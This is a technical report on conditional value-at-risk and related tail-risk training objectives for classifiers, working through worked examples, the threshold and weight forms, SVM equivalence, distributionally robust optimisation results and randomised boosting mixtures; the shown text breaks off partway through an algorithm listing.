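# Tail-risk training objectives for classifiers: conditional value-at-risk and its smooth surrogates

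## What a tail-risk loss measures

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as card payments into fraudulent or legitimate. Training normally adjusts the classifier to minimize its average error on a set of labelled examples. A tail-risk objective averages only over the examples with the largest errors, for instance the worst 5%. The most common objective of this kind is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which came into machine learning from finance, where it measures how much a portfolio loses on its bad days. Royset (2022), in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, traces the spread of such measures from banks and insurers to engineering design, operations management and statistics.

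People use a tail-risk loss because a good average can hide bad cases. Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019) note in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* that ordinary training accepts occasional large losses on difficult examples to do well on average. Royset points out that the average suits decisions that people repeat many times and whose fluctuations matter little to them. It suits a driverless car badly, because the car has to perform well nearly all the time and smooth journeys do not make up for a crash.

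### The loss of one example and the average over all

The per-example loss measures how badly the classifier did on one training example. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct class. The loss is 0.05 for a probability of 0.95, 0.69 for 0.5, and about 2.1 for 0.12. It has no upper limit, so a confident mistake can produce a very large loss.

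Suppose a classifier has these losses on ten examples, in rising order:

0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60, 1.20, 2.10

They add up to 5.00, so the mean is 0.50. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is training that makes this mean as small as possible. With n examples, and ℓᵢ(w) for the loss on example i when the classifier has parameters w, ERM looks for the w that minimises

(1/n) · (ℓ₁(w) + … + ℓₙ(w)).

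The last two examples account for 3.30 of the 5.00, so they contribute heavily to the ERM objective. But a change that raises the loss on one of them still improves the objective if it lowers the combined loss on the other eight by more.

This report often uses three terms from optimisation. The gradient is the list of slopes of the objective, one for each parameter, and training takes many small steps against it. A minibatch is a small random sample of the examples. Each step uses the average over a minibatch in place of the average over the whole set, because a full pass over the data at every step would take too much computation. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. Convexity is useful because every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, as Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) note in *Optimization of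 Conditional Value-at-Risk*. The loss of a neural network is usually not convex in its parameters.

### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Let α be the fraction of examples that counts as the tail, so that α = 0.05 means the worst 5%. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the smallest level such that at most a fraction α of the losses are above it. It is a quantile, like the median, but with a share 1−α of the losses at or below it instead of half. For the ten losses and α = 0.2, VaR is 0.60, since exactly two losses are above it.

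VaR marks where the tail begins and does not depend on how large the losses beyond that point are. If the largest loss in the list rose from 2.10 to 21.00, VaR at α = 0.2 would still be 0.60. CVaR is the average loss in the tail. At α = 0.2 the tail consists of the two worst losses, so CVaR is (1.20 + 2.10)/2 = 1.65. If the largest loss were 21.00, CVaR would be 11.10.

Royset gives an example in which VaR and CVaR lead to opposite decisions. Two options have random losses with the same mean and standard deviation, but the first can lose as much as 1 and the second at most 1/3. At α = 0.2, the first option has a slightly lower VaR (0.106 against 0.122) but a much higher CVaR (0.404 against 0.230).

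With a finite set of examples the tail may not hold a whole number of losses. At α = 0.25 the tail of ten examples is two and a half examples long, so half of the third-worst loss counts:

(2.10 + 1.20 + ½ · 0.60) / 2.5 = 1.44.

In general, let k be αn rounded down. The tail-risk loss is the sum of the k largest losses plus the fraction αn − k of the next largest, all divided by αn.

Many descriptions of CVaR skip this step and call it the average of the losses beyond VaR. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) corrects this mistake with an example of six scenarios in which the tail is also two and a half losses long. In the ten-loss list at α = 0.25, neither the average of the losses strictly above VaR (1.65) nor the average of those at or above VaR (1.30) equals CVaR. Both averages also jump as α changes.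 The average of the losses strictly above VaR stays at 1.65 as α grows from 0.2 towards 0.3, then drops to 1.30, whereas CVaR falls continuously from 1.65 to 1.30.

| Tail fraction α | What the tail contains | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all ten losses | – | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | the worst five | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | the worst two and half of the third | 0.60 | 1.44 |
| 0.2 | the worst two | 0.60 | 1.65 |
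| 0.1 | the worst one | 1.20 | 2.10 |
| 0.05 | half of the worst one | 2.10 | 2.10 |

At α = 1 the tail contains every example and CVaR is the mean loss, so ERM is a special case of CVaR training. As α shrinks towards 0, CVaR rises to the largest loss. With ten examples, it reaches the largest loss at α = 0.1 and stays there for smaller α, because the tail then holds at most one example, the worst. The tail fraction α therefore sets how much the objective emphasizes the worst case over the average. CVaR is harder to optimize than to define because the examples in the tail change as the parameters do, so it is usually rewritten as a minimum over a loss threshold or a maximum over example weights.

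### What the worst cases cost the rest

Lowering the tail average generally raises losses elsewhere. Laguel, Pillutla and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Superquantiles at Work* with a toy regression problem, where the task is to predict a number instead of a class. They generated noisy points from two quadratic curves, 80% from one and 20% from another with completely different coefficients. They fitted a single quadratic to all the points twice, once by ordinary least squares, which is ERM with squared error as the loss, and once by minimising CVaR with α = 0.1. The residual of a point is its absolute distance from the fitted curve.

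| Residual | Least squares | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.23 | 10.62 |
| 80th percentile | 9.73 | 13.94 |
| 90th percentile | 17.29 | 15.93 |
| 95th percentile | 24.00 | 17.83 |
| Mean in the 80% group | 4.59 | 9.88 |
| Mean in the 20% group | 17.76 | 13.62 |

CVaR training cut the 95th percentile by about a quarter but raised the mean by nearly half. The 80th percentile also got worse, so only the far end of the distribution improved. Least squares fits the majority closely and the minority poorly. The CVaR fit lies between the two groups, which more than doubles the majority's average residual.

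The tradeoff is this steep partly because a single quadratic with three coefficients cannot fit two different curves, so any improvement for one group worsens the fit for the other. A more flexible model, or an input that distinguished the groups, would reduce or remove the tradeoff. When a classifier cannot fit all groups well at once, the tradeoff runs in the same direction, but the rate in this example does not carry over.

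CVaR is attractive because it is sensitive to how bad the worst cases are, but this sensitivity is a drawback if those cases are mistakes in the data. The table does not show this drawback. The worst losses in a data set come from both hard examples and mislabeled ones, and a mislabeled example tends to get a high loss precisely when the classifier is right about it. Laguel and colleagues assume that someone has already removed the outliers, so that the remaining extreme points are relevant to the task. Sarykalin and colleagues make a similar point about finance, where estimates of VaR are statistically more stable than estimates of CVaR, and ignoring the extreme tail can be an advantage when the model of that tail is poor.

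### Detectors

A detector is a two-class classifier that separates harmful inputs from harmless ones. It scores each input and flags those that score above a cut-off. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that it lets through. Raising the cut-off to lower the false positive rate either raises the false negative rate or leaves it unchanged.

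Suppose the ten losses from the earlier example come from a classifier that scores each payment by its probability of fraud, and five of the payments are frauds. The frauds have losses of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 and 1.20; undoing the logarithm gives scores of 0.90, 0.82, 0.74, 0.55 and 0.30. The legitimate payments have losses of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 2.10, which correspond to scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.14, 0.18 and 0.88. With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier flags four of the five frauds and one of the five legitimate payments, so both error rates are 20%. Removing the false alarm requires a cut-off above 0.88, and the classifier then catches only one of the five frauds.

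The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of harmful inputs caught against the false positive rate at every cut-off. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Here the fraudulent payment scores higher than the legitimate one in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.84. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

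All four lost pairs involve the same legitimate payment, the one with score 0.88 and loss 2.10, which gives some support for training on the tail. The other member of the worst 20% is the fraud with score 0.30. If further training raised its score to 0.55, its loss would fall from 1.20 to 0.60 and CVaR at α = 0.2 would fall from 1.65 to 1.35, but AUC would stay at 0.84 and the share of frauds caught with no false alarms would not change. At a cut-off of 0.5, the same change would reduce the false negative rate to zero. Whether a better tail average makes a better detector therefore depends on which class the tail examples come from and where the operator sets the cut-off. An operator who handles millions of legitimate payments and can tolerate very few false alarms cares only about the left end of the ROC curve. Partial AUC measures the area under that part of the curve, where false positive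 rates are low.

### Two replacements that share the name "surrogate"

Cross-entropy itself stands in for the number of errors, which is what users of a classifier usually care about. The error count makes a poor training objective because it is not convex and its gradient is zero almost everywhere, since a tiny change in the parameters usually changes no decision. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the standard remedy, which is to replace the count with a convex surrogate, a convex function that equals 1 at the decision boundary and is never below the count. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, meets this definition when its logarithm has base 2. With natural logarithms, the loss at the boundary is 0.69. Two of the ten losses exceed 0.69, and these are the detector's two errors at a cut-off of 0.5.

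Laguel and colleagues note that the CVaR objective is in general not differentiable, which is awkward for software that relies on gradients. This difficulty comes from CVaR itself, whatever the per-example loss. Suppose α = 0.2 and a training step makes the second-worst and third-worst losses equal. A small change in the parameters then decides which of the two examples is in the tail, and the gradient jumps when they switch. Laguel and colleagues keep the per-example loss and replace CVaR with a smooth approximation, and they too use the term "smooth surrogates".

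A loss surrogate is a stand-in for the error count, and a smooth CVaR surrogate is a stand-in for CVaR. A training run can use either without the other. Minimising the exact CVaR of cross-entropy uses only a loss surrogate. A smoothed version of the quadratic regression above would use only a smooth CVaR surrogate, since it involves no error count. The two surrogates' inaccuracies are also separate, so a proof that a smooth function stays within 0.01 of CVaR does not show how close cross-entropy is to the error count.

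### Names and symbols in the literature

CVaR is also called expected shortfall, superquantile, average value-at-risk, tail value-at-risk and mean excess loss. The notation causes mistakes more often than the names do, because many authors state the level as the share of losses below the tail instead of the share inside it.

| Work | The worst 5% in its symbols | Its letter for the loss threshold τ |
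|---|---|---|
| Rockafellar and Uryasev | β = 0.95 | α |
| Sarykalin and colleagues | α = 0.95 | C |
| Royset | α = 0.95 | γ |
| Laguel and colleagues | p = 0.95 | η |
| Curi and colleagues | α = 0.05 | ℓ |

α has three different meanings across these five works. A reader who mistakes Royset's α = 0.95 for a tail fraction would average nearly all of the ten losses and get 0.52 instead of the intended 2.10.

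## From portfolio risk to a trainable objective, 2000 to 2016

VaR was already a popular measure of portfolio risk when Rockafellar and Uryasev wrote their 1999 manuscript on CVaR, which the *Journal of Risk* published in 2000. They objected that VaR ignores the size of the losses beyond it and is hard to minimise. One of their examples is a portfolio of Japanese shares and options, hedged by adjusting a single option. At α = 0.05 its VaR was −205,927, a negative loss, so the portfolio would gain at least 205,927 on 95% of days. Its CVaR, the average loss on the remaining 5% of days, was 1,183,040.

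### Coherence

Why VaR is hard to minimise is easiest to see from a list of properties that Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed for any measure of risk. They call a measure coherent if it has all four. In terms of losses, the properties are:

- Monotonicity: if X never loses more than Y, then X is no riskier than Y.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain loss of c to X raises its risk by exactly c.
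- Positive homogeneity: doubling every loss doubles the risk, and likewise for any other positive factor.
- Subadditivity: the risk of X and Y held together is at most the risk of X plus the risk of Y.

VaR has the first three properties but lacks subadditivity. Suppose a bank lends 100 to each of two firms, which each have an independent 4% chance of defaulting. At α = 0.05, each loan alone has a VaR of 0, because the chance of a loss is below 5%. The chance that at least one firm defaults is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so the two loans together have a VaR of 100. CVaR is subadditive in this example, since it is 80 for each loan and 103.2 for the pair, well below the sum of 160.

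Subadditivity and positive homogeneity together make a measure convex, so a violation can mislead an optimiser. If the bank has only 100 to lend and splits it between the firms, the two measures give opposite advice:

| Share lent to the first firm | VaR, α = 0.05 | CVaR, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 80.0 |
| 25% | 25 | 65.8 |
| 50% | 50 | 51.6 |
| 75% | 25 | 65.8 |
| 100% | 0 | 80.0 |

VaR has a minimum at each end and is highest at the even split, where CVaR is lowest. With many assets, VaR can have many local minima, and an optimiser that moves downhill stops at the nearest one. Rockafellar and Uryasev note that VaR is coherent when losses are normally distributed, and they credit Pflug with the proof that CVaR is coherent in general. A trained classifier's losses are rarely normally distributed, since most are close to zero and a few are large.

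### The threshold form

Rockafellar and Uryasev's main contribution was a formula that gives CVaR without first finding VaR. For a model with parameters w and any number τ, let

F(w, τ) = τ + (1/(αn)) · [max(ℓ₁(w) − τ, 0) + … + max(ℓₙ(w) − τ, 0)].

The hinge function max(s, 0) equals s when s is positive and zero otherwise, so each term in the brackets is the amount by which a loss exceeds the threshold τ, or zero if it does not. The claim is that the minimum of F over τ is the CVaR of the model's losses.

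To see why, hold the model fixed and raise τ slightly. The first term grows at rate 1. Each loss above τ has its excess shrink at the same rate, so if k losses are above τ, the second term falls at rate k/(αn). The slope of F in τ is therefore

1 − k/(αn) = 1 − (share of losses above τ)/α.

The slope of F is negative when more than a fraction α of the losses exceed τ, and positive when fewer do. F is therefore smallest when τ is the (1−α)-quantile of the losses, which is VaR.

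It remains to check the value there. Take α below 1, let k now be αn rounded down, and let L be the loss ranked k+1 from the top, which is VaR. Setting τ = L gives

L + (sum of the k largest losses − k·L)/(αn) = (sum of the k largest losses + (αn − k)·L)/(αn).

The right-hand side is the tail average, including the fractional share of the last loss. For the ten-loss example at α = 0.2, αn is 2 and the formula gives:

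| τ | Losses above τ | Total excess | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.30 | 3 | 3.00 | 1.80 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 2.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.65 |
| 1.20 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.65 |
| 2.10 | 0 | 0 | 2.10 |

F is 1.65 for every τ from 0.60 to 1.20, because exactly two losses are above any threshold between those values and the slope is 1 − 2/2 = 0. VaR is 0.60, the left end of this interval. At α = 0.25, the slope is −0.2 just below 0.60 and +0.2 just above it, so 0.60 is the only minimiser, and F there is 0.60 + 2.10/2.5 = 1.44.

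Rockafellar and Uryasev's original proof follows the same steps but assumes a continuous loss distribution, in which no single loss value has positive probability. A finite training set violates this assumption. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to cover losses from finite samples.

The formula matters for training because minimising F over w and τ jointly gives the same result as minimising CVaR over w. The optimiser can therefore update w and τ together, without sorting the losses or keeping a list of the examples in the tail. When it finishes, τ is the VaR of the trained model, though it may be another minimising value if F is flat in τ at its minimum.

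### Convexity, and where it fails

Suppose each loss ℓᵢ(w) is convex in w, as cross-entropy is for a linear classifier. Then ℓᵢ(w) − τ is jointly convex in w and τ, since subtracting τ adds a linear term. The hinge is convex and nondecreasing, so applying it to ℓᵢ(w) − τ preserves joint convexity. F is τ plus a sum of these hinge terms with positive coefficients, so it is jointly convex too. Minimising a jointly convex function over one of its variables leaves a convex function of the rest, so CVaR is convex in w and any local minimum is global.

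The argument fails at its first step for neural networks, because their loss need not be convex in the weights. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight u and the result by a weight v, and is trained on a single example with input 1 and a positive label. Its cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(−uv)). This loss is 0.02 at both u = v = 2 and u = v = −2, but 0.69 at their midpoint, u = v = 0. A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. With only one example, CVaR equals this loss at every α, so CVaR is not convex either. The gradient is also zero at the midpoint, so gradient descent started there would never change the weights.

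ERM has the same problem with the same network, and people still train neural networks with it. Tail training loses the guarantee of a global minimum, but the threshold form remains exact because the derivation held w fixed and assumed nothing about how the losses depend on it. F also remains convex in τ for each fixed w.

### The weight form

CVaR can also be written as a maximum. Give each example a weight qᵢ, with weights that add up to 1 and none above 1/(αn). The weight form states that CVaR is the largest weighted average loss possible under these rules:

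The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) of a classifier's training losses is the largest weighted average of those losses when the weights are nonnegative, sum to 1, and are each at most 1/(αn). Here n is the number of training examples and α is the fraction of examples in the tail. If ℓᵢ(w) is the loss on example i with model parameters w, and qᵢ is the weight on that loss, then CVaR = max over q of q₁ℓ₁(w) + … + qₙℓₙ(w), with 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ 1/(αn) and q₁ + … + qₙ = 1.

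The link with the threshold form is an instance of duality, in which the maximum of one problem equals the minimum of another. For any permitted weights qᵢ and any τ, the weighted average loss equals τ plus the weighted average of ℓᵢ − τ, because the weights add up to 1. Each term qᵢ(ℓᵢ − τ) is at most max(ℓᵢ − τ, 0)/(αn), because qᵢ is between zero and the cap, 1/(αn). Every permitted weighted average is therefore at most F(w, τ). Giving the largest losses the full cap and the next one the remaining weight produces the tail average, which is also the minimum of F over τ, so the maximum and minimum are equal. In the ten-loss example at α = 0.25, the cap is 0.4, and weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 on the three worst losses give 0.84 + 0.48 + 0.12 = 1.44.

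The inequality lets a programmer check an approximate solution without knowing the exact one, because any τ gives an upper bound on CVaR and any permitted weights give a lower bound.

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises a model's loss under the worst reweighting of the data within a stated set. CVaR training is DRO in which the set contains every weighting that gives each example at most 1/α times its ERM weight of 1/n. At α = 0.05, an example can count up to 20 times as much as it does under ERM.

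This reading gives a guarantee about groups. Suppose a training set has 10,000 payments and α = 0.05. Equal weights on any group of 500 or more payments respect the cap of 1/500, so the group's mean loss is at most the CVaR. The guarantee holds for every such group at once, without anyone labelling the groups in advance. But it can be very pessimistic, because the 500 worst payments may have nothing in common, and CVaR may then be far above the mean loss of any recognisable group. The adversary cannot add examples, so the guarantee does not cover kinds of payment missing from the data.

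Artzner and colleagues showed that every coherent risk measure, including CVaR, is the largest average loss over some set of probability distributions. The set differs between measures, and a single number, α, determines CVaR's set.

### Linear programmes over sampled scenarios

The software of 2000 handled the threshold form as a linear programme, which is the minimisation of a linear function subject to linear constraints. The hinge is not linear, but an extra variable uᵢ for each loss can take its place. One minimises

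τ + (u₁ + … + uₙ)/(αn), subject to uᵢ ≥ 0 and uᵢ ≥ ℓᵢ(w) − τ for every i.

Minimisation lowers each uᵢ to the larger of its two lower limits, where it equals the hinge. The whole problem is linear if the losses are linear in w. Portfolio losses are linear because w holds the share of money in each asset, and the loss is minus the sum of the shares times the returns. In their 2016 chapter *CVaR Minimizations in Support Vector Machines*, Gotoh and Takeda single out portfolio selection as the case where minimising CVaR over a sample is a linear programme.

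Rockafellar and Uryasev tested the method on a problem with a known answer. They divided money between US large-company shares, US small-company shares and long-term government bonds, and required an expected return of 1.1% a month. They proved that when returns are normally distributed and the return requirement is binding, the portfolio with the lowest variance also has the lowest CVaR. A standard method finds that portfolio exactly. They then solved the linear programme with between 1,000 and 20,000 random scenarios of monthly returns and compared the results with the exact portfolio. The longest run took a minute and a half on a 300 MHz Pentium II.

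| α = 0.05 | Large companies | Bonds | Small companies | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 45.2% | 11.6% | 43.2% | 0.1159 |
| 5,000 scenarios | 58.0% | 6.6% | 35.4% | 0.1166 |
| 20,000 scenarios | 49.0% | 10.1% | 40.9% | 0.1172 |

The estimated CVaR was within about 1% of the exact value even when the portfolio was far from the optimal one. Rockafellar and Uryasev explain that CVaR changes little with the positions near the optimum. The estimate was less accurate for small tails. At α = 0.01, only ten of 1,000 scenarios fall in the tail, and the estimate was 5% too low. Using a Sobol sequence to spread the scenarios more evenly brought all the CVaR errors below 1% with 10,000 or more scenarios, but the error was 8% with 1,000 scenarios at α = 0.01.

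The method soon spread to other portfolio problems. Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002), in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, limited CVaR instead of minimising it, so that an investor could maximise expected return while keeping the tail average below a chosen level. Setting limits at several values of α let the investor shape the upper end of the loss distribution. The equivalent for a classifier would be ERM with a limit on the tail average.

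This method cannot train deep networks. A network's loss is not linear in its weights, so the constraint uᵢ ≥ ℓᵢ(w) − τ is not linear either, and the problem is no longer a linear programme. Size is also an obstacle, because a million training examples would add a million variables and a million constraints linking them to the network, and checking each constraint takes one evaluation of the network.

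Rockafellar and Uryasev's second method is closer to how people train networks. For the Japanese portfolio they minimised F directly with a subgradient algorithm, which can handle functions with kinks. At a kink, a subgradient replaces the gradient and may take any value between the slopes on either side. Losses above τ get full weight in the subgradient, losses below τ get none, and a loss exactly at τ may get any weight in between. The method requires no extra variables, however many scenarios there are. Adjusting four options at once took four to eight minutes and lowered CVaR from 2,022,060 to 37,335, compared with 363,556 for the best hedge with a single instrument. Each step still summed over all the scenarios, which minibatches are meant to avoid. In 2006 Alexander, Coleman and Li instead replaced the kink with a smooth curve.

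### Support vector machines as tail training

One family of classifiers turned out to be minimising CVaR already. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a flat boundary, w·x + b = 0, chosen to keep the examples far from it. With labels y of +1 and −1, an example's signed distance from the boundary is y(w·x + b)/‖w‖, which is positive if the example is on the correct side. The margin error is minus this distance. The original, hard-margin SVM minimises the largest margin error, so a single mislabelled example can determine the boundary.

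In 2000, Schölkopf and colleagues introduced the ν-SVM, a more tolerant version whose parameter ν is an upper limit on the fraction of examples that fall short of the margin ρ. Perez-Cruz and colleagues extended it in 2003 by fixing the length of the weight vector w at 1 and letting ρ be negative. *A Linear Classification Model Based on Conditional Geometric Score* (Gotoh and Takeda, 2004) presented a classifier based on CVaR and distances to the boundary, and proved it equivalent to the ν-SVM for some parameter settings. *ν-Support Vector Machine as Conditional Value-at-Risk Minimization* (Takeda and Sugiyama, 2008) showed that the extended ν-SVM minimises the CVaR of the margin errors, with ν as the tail fraction α.

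The proof takes one line of algebra. Multiply the threshold form by α, which does not change where its minimum is, and write ρ for −τ and ξᵢ for the excess of the i-th margin error over τ. The result is

−αρ + (ξ₁ + … + ξₙ)/n,

which is the objective of the extended ν-SVM. The margin is therefore the loss threshold with its sign reversed. The hard-margin SVM corresponds to a tail of one example, and a larger α makes the classifier less sensitive to a single outlier.

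Even with a linear classifier, this problem is not always convex, because requiring ‖w‖ = 1 confines w to the surface of a sphere. Takeda and Sugiyama showed that whether it can be made convex depends on the sign of the lowest CVaR that any boundary can reach. If it is negative, the tail examples are on average on the correct side of the boundary, and relaxing the requirement to ‖w‖ ≤ 1 makes the problem convex. If it is positive, the relaxed problem has the useless solution w = 0. The lowest CVaR rises as α shrinks, so for overlapping classes the hard cases are those with small tails. Their algorithm finds the global minimum in these cases in a finite number of steps, but they reported no running times, and their upper bound on the number of steps is the number of faces of the feasible region, which can be very large.

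They also asked whether a lower tail average means fewer mistakes on new data. They proved that when the CVaR is negative, the error rate is, with high probability, at most α plus a term that shrinks as the CVaR falls further below zero. The bound is never below α, and reducing α makes the CVaR less negative, which increases the second term. When even the VaR is positive, their theorem gives only a lower bound on the error rate, and reducing that bound allows fewer mistakes but does not guarantee them. In experiments in 2003, Perez-Cruz and colleagues had found that classifiers trained with values of α too small for the original ν-SVM often generalised better than those trained with values it could handle.

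The ν-SVM can also fail when one class is rare, as is usual for detectors. Suppose 1% of payments are frauds and α = 0.05. Shifting the boundary so that every payment lies one unit further on the legitimate side raises each fraud's margin error by 1 and lowers each legitimate payment's by 1. Once all the frauds are in the tail, they make up a fifth of it, so the shift changes the tail average by (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6. Repeating the shift lowers the objective without limit, and the classifier ends up calling every payment legitimate. Crisp and Burges had found in 2000 that α can be at most twice the share of the rarer class, which is 2% here. Perez-Cruz and colleagues removed this cap on α by averaging the excesses separately within each class. Cross-entropy avoids the problem because the losses of legitimate payments cannot fall below zero, while those of frauds keep growing.

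## When tail training changes a classifier and when it does not, 2018 to 2024

Support vector machines minimise the CVaR of one particular loss, the margin error. Fan, Lyu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Average Top-k Loss*, extended the idea to any per-example loss, including cross-entropy. Their average top-k loss is the mean of the k largest losses in the training set, which is CVaR with α = k/n. An earlier proposal used only the k-th largest loss, which is a quantile, like VaR, and is not convex. The survey *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning* (2022) describes the average top-k loss as a widely used replacement for the k-th largest loss.

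Fan and colleagues expected tail training to produce better classifiers because cross-entropy penalises examples that the classifier already gets right. An example whose correct class has probability 0.8 still adds 0.22 to the total loss. ERM may misclassify a small, unusual cluster of examples to slightly reduce the loss on many easy ones. The threshold form ignores losses below τ, so the easy examples no longer count and the classifier can fit the small cluster.

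They tested this with linear classifiers on eight standard data sets. The table gives the percentage of test examples misclassified after training on the logistic loss, averaged over ten random data splits.

| Data set | Largest loss only | Mean loss (ERM) | Average top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monk | 22.41 | 20.46 | 16.76 |
| Australian | 19.88 | 14.27 | 11.70 |
| German | 28.24 | 25.36 | 23.28 |
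| Phoneme | 28.67 | 25.50 | 24.17 |
| Splice | 23.57 | 17.25 | 16.12 |
| Madelon | 47.85 | 40.68 | 39.65 |
| Titanic | 26.50 | 22.77 | 22.44 |
| Spambase | 21.30 | 8.36 | 8.36 |

In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the average top-k loss never did worse than ERM, but the comparison favours it because they chose the k with the best results on separate validation data for each data set, and the options included k = n, which is ERM. They measured the ordinary error rate, so the experiment tested whether tail training reduces errors overall, not whether it helps the worst cases.

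### The collapse theorem

Hu, Niu and colleagues proved a negative result for a large family of DRO objectives in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016), which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018. Zhai, Dan and colleagues gave a much shorter proof for CVaR in *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021). Both results concern the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a misclassified example and 0 for a correct one, so its mean is the error rate, e.

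Suppose a classifier misclassifies a fraction e of n examples. In falling order, its losses are en ones followed by zeros. If e is at least α, the tail contains nothing but ones and CVaR is 1. If e is below α, the tail contains all the ones and some zeros, so its losses add up to en, and dividing by αn gives e/α. In both cases

CVaR = min(1, e/α).

A classifier with an error rate of 3% has a CVaR of 30% at α = 10%, because three in every ten tail examples are errors. At an error rate of 4%, CVaR is 40%. Since CVaR never falls as the error rate rises, a classifier with the lowest possible error rate also has the lowest possible CVaR. Someone who judges classifiers by their errors therefore gains nothing by minimising CVaR instead of the error rate.

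The converse holds only if at least one available classifier has an error rate below α, because otherwise every classifier has a CVaR of 1. At α = 2%, for example, a classifier with an error rate of 3% and one with an error rate of 50% both have a CVaR of 1.

Hu and colleagues' theorem covers DRO over all distributions within a distance δ of the training data, measured by an f-divergence such as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With 0/1 losses, the worst reweighting multiplies the weight of every error by the same factor, so the worst-case error rate depends only on the error rate e and δ. With the KL divergence and δ = 0.5, an error rate of 10% becomes a worst-case rate of about 50%. A lower error rate always gives a lower worst-case rate, unless the worst-case rate has already reached 100%.

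Hu and colleagues also trained linear classifiers with cross-entropy on eight data sets, using this divergence and this δ. DRO training gave a higher test error than ERM on all eight. The gap ranged from 0.1 percentage points on Adult (15.4% against 15.3%) to 5.6 points on Satimage (30.8% against 25.2%). Their theorem implies that the DRO classifiers' worst-case error rates were no lower than ERM's either. DRO achieved the best worst-case cross-entropy, so the optimisation worked, but it did not reduce the number of errors. Fan and colleagues avoided such increases in error by tuning k on validation data, whereas Hu and colleagues kept δ fixed.

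### What the proof assumes

The proof requires a deterministic classifier, 0/1 loss, and a tail taken over all the examples together. If any of these conditions is dropped, minimising CVaR and minimising the error rate can lead to different classifiers.

With the 0/1 loss, CVaR at a fixed α depends only on the number of errors, so a low CVaR can hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose 50 of 1,000 payments are foreign. Classifier A makes ten errors, all on foreign payments. Classifier B makes 20 errors, one on a foreign payment and 19 on domestic ones. At α = 10%, A has the lower CVaR, 10% against 20%, but it misclassifies 20% of foreign payments and B only 2%. An objective that compares the error rates of the two groups would favour B.

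Hu and colleagues used this to repair DRO. In their version, the user divides the training data into groups, and the reweighting can change the weight of a whole group but not of single examples inside it. They tried it with the classes as groups and measured the worst-case error rate over reweightings of the classes:

| Data set | Overall error, ERM | Overall error, grouped DRO | Worst-case error, ERM | Worst-case error, grouped DRO |
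|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 22.4% | 33.4% | 62.3% | 36.7% |
| Adult | 15.3% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Letter | 14.3% | 19.3% | 36.6% | 22.5% |
| Satimage | 25.2% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 39.6% |

On the first three data sets, grouped DRO cut the worst-case error by more than a third but raised the overall error. On Satimage, it raised the overall error by seven points without reducing the worst-case error. The method requires the groups to be defined in advance. For detectors, taking the tail over only the harmless inputs has a similar effect, since it makes the false positive rate the target instead of the overall error rate.

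### Randomised classifiers

Zhai and colleagues use a classifier that picks one of several models at random for each prediction, so its answer to the same example can vary. Its loss on an example is the probability of an error, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

They give an example with five models, each correct on 90% of the data, in which no two models misclassify the same example. A mixture that picks one of the five uniformly at random therefore has an error probability of 0.2 on half the examples and zero on the other half. At α = 10%, each model alone has a CVaR of 1, while the mixture has a CVaR of 0.2. The average error rate is 10% for both.

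More generally, a randomised classifier never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same average error rate e. In the weight form, no example's weight exceeds 1/(αn), so the weighted average of the randomised classifier's error probabilities is at most the smaller of e/α and 1, which is the deterministic classifier's CVaR.

The mixture still gets about 10% of its predictions wrong, but the errors fall on different examples from one draw to the next, and no example is certain to fail. This is a benefit if the examples are people and the concern is that the classifier always fails the same ones. For a detector it can be a weakness. Zhai and colleagues warn that a person could resubmit a credit card application until a randomised model approves it. Similarly, a harmful input with a 20% chance of getting past a detector has a 67% chance of getting through at least once in five independent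 attempts. In the five-model example, a majority vote would be right every time, so voting would be a better use of those models than randomising. Voting helps less with real models because they share more of their errors.

To build such mixtures, Zhai and colleagues use boosting, which trains a series of models and gives more weight each time to examples that earlier models got wrong. One variant, LPBoost, uses a linear programme to choose example weights, each at most 1/(αn), that minimise the highest weighted accuracy among the models trained so far. Zhai and colleagues proved that this minimum equals 1 minus the lowest CVaR that any random mixture of those models can reach. Adding a model with higher accuracy under these weights can therefore lower that CVaR.

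LPBoost needs a new series of models for every α. Their own algorithm, α-AdaLPBoost, trains one series for all values of α:

1. Give all examples equal weight and train a model.
2. Multiply the weight of each example that the latest model misclassified by exp(η), rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and train the next model. Repeat until there are enough models.
3. Use a linear programme on validation data to find the mixing probabilities with the lowest CVaR at the chosen α.

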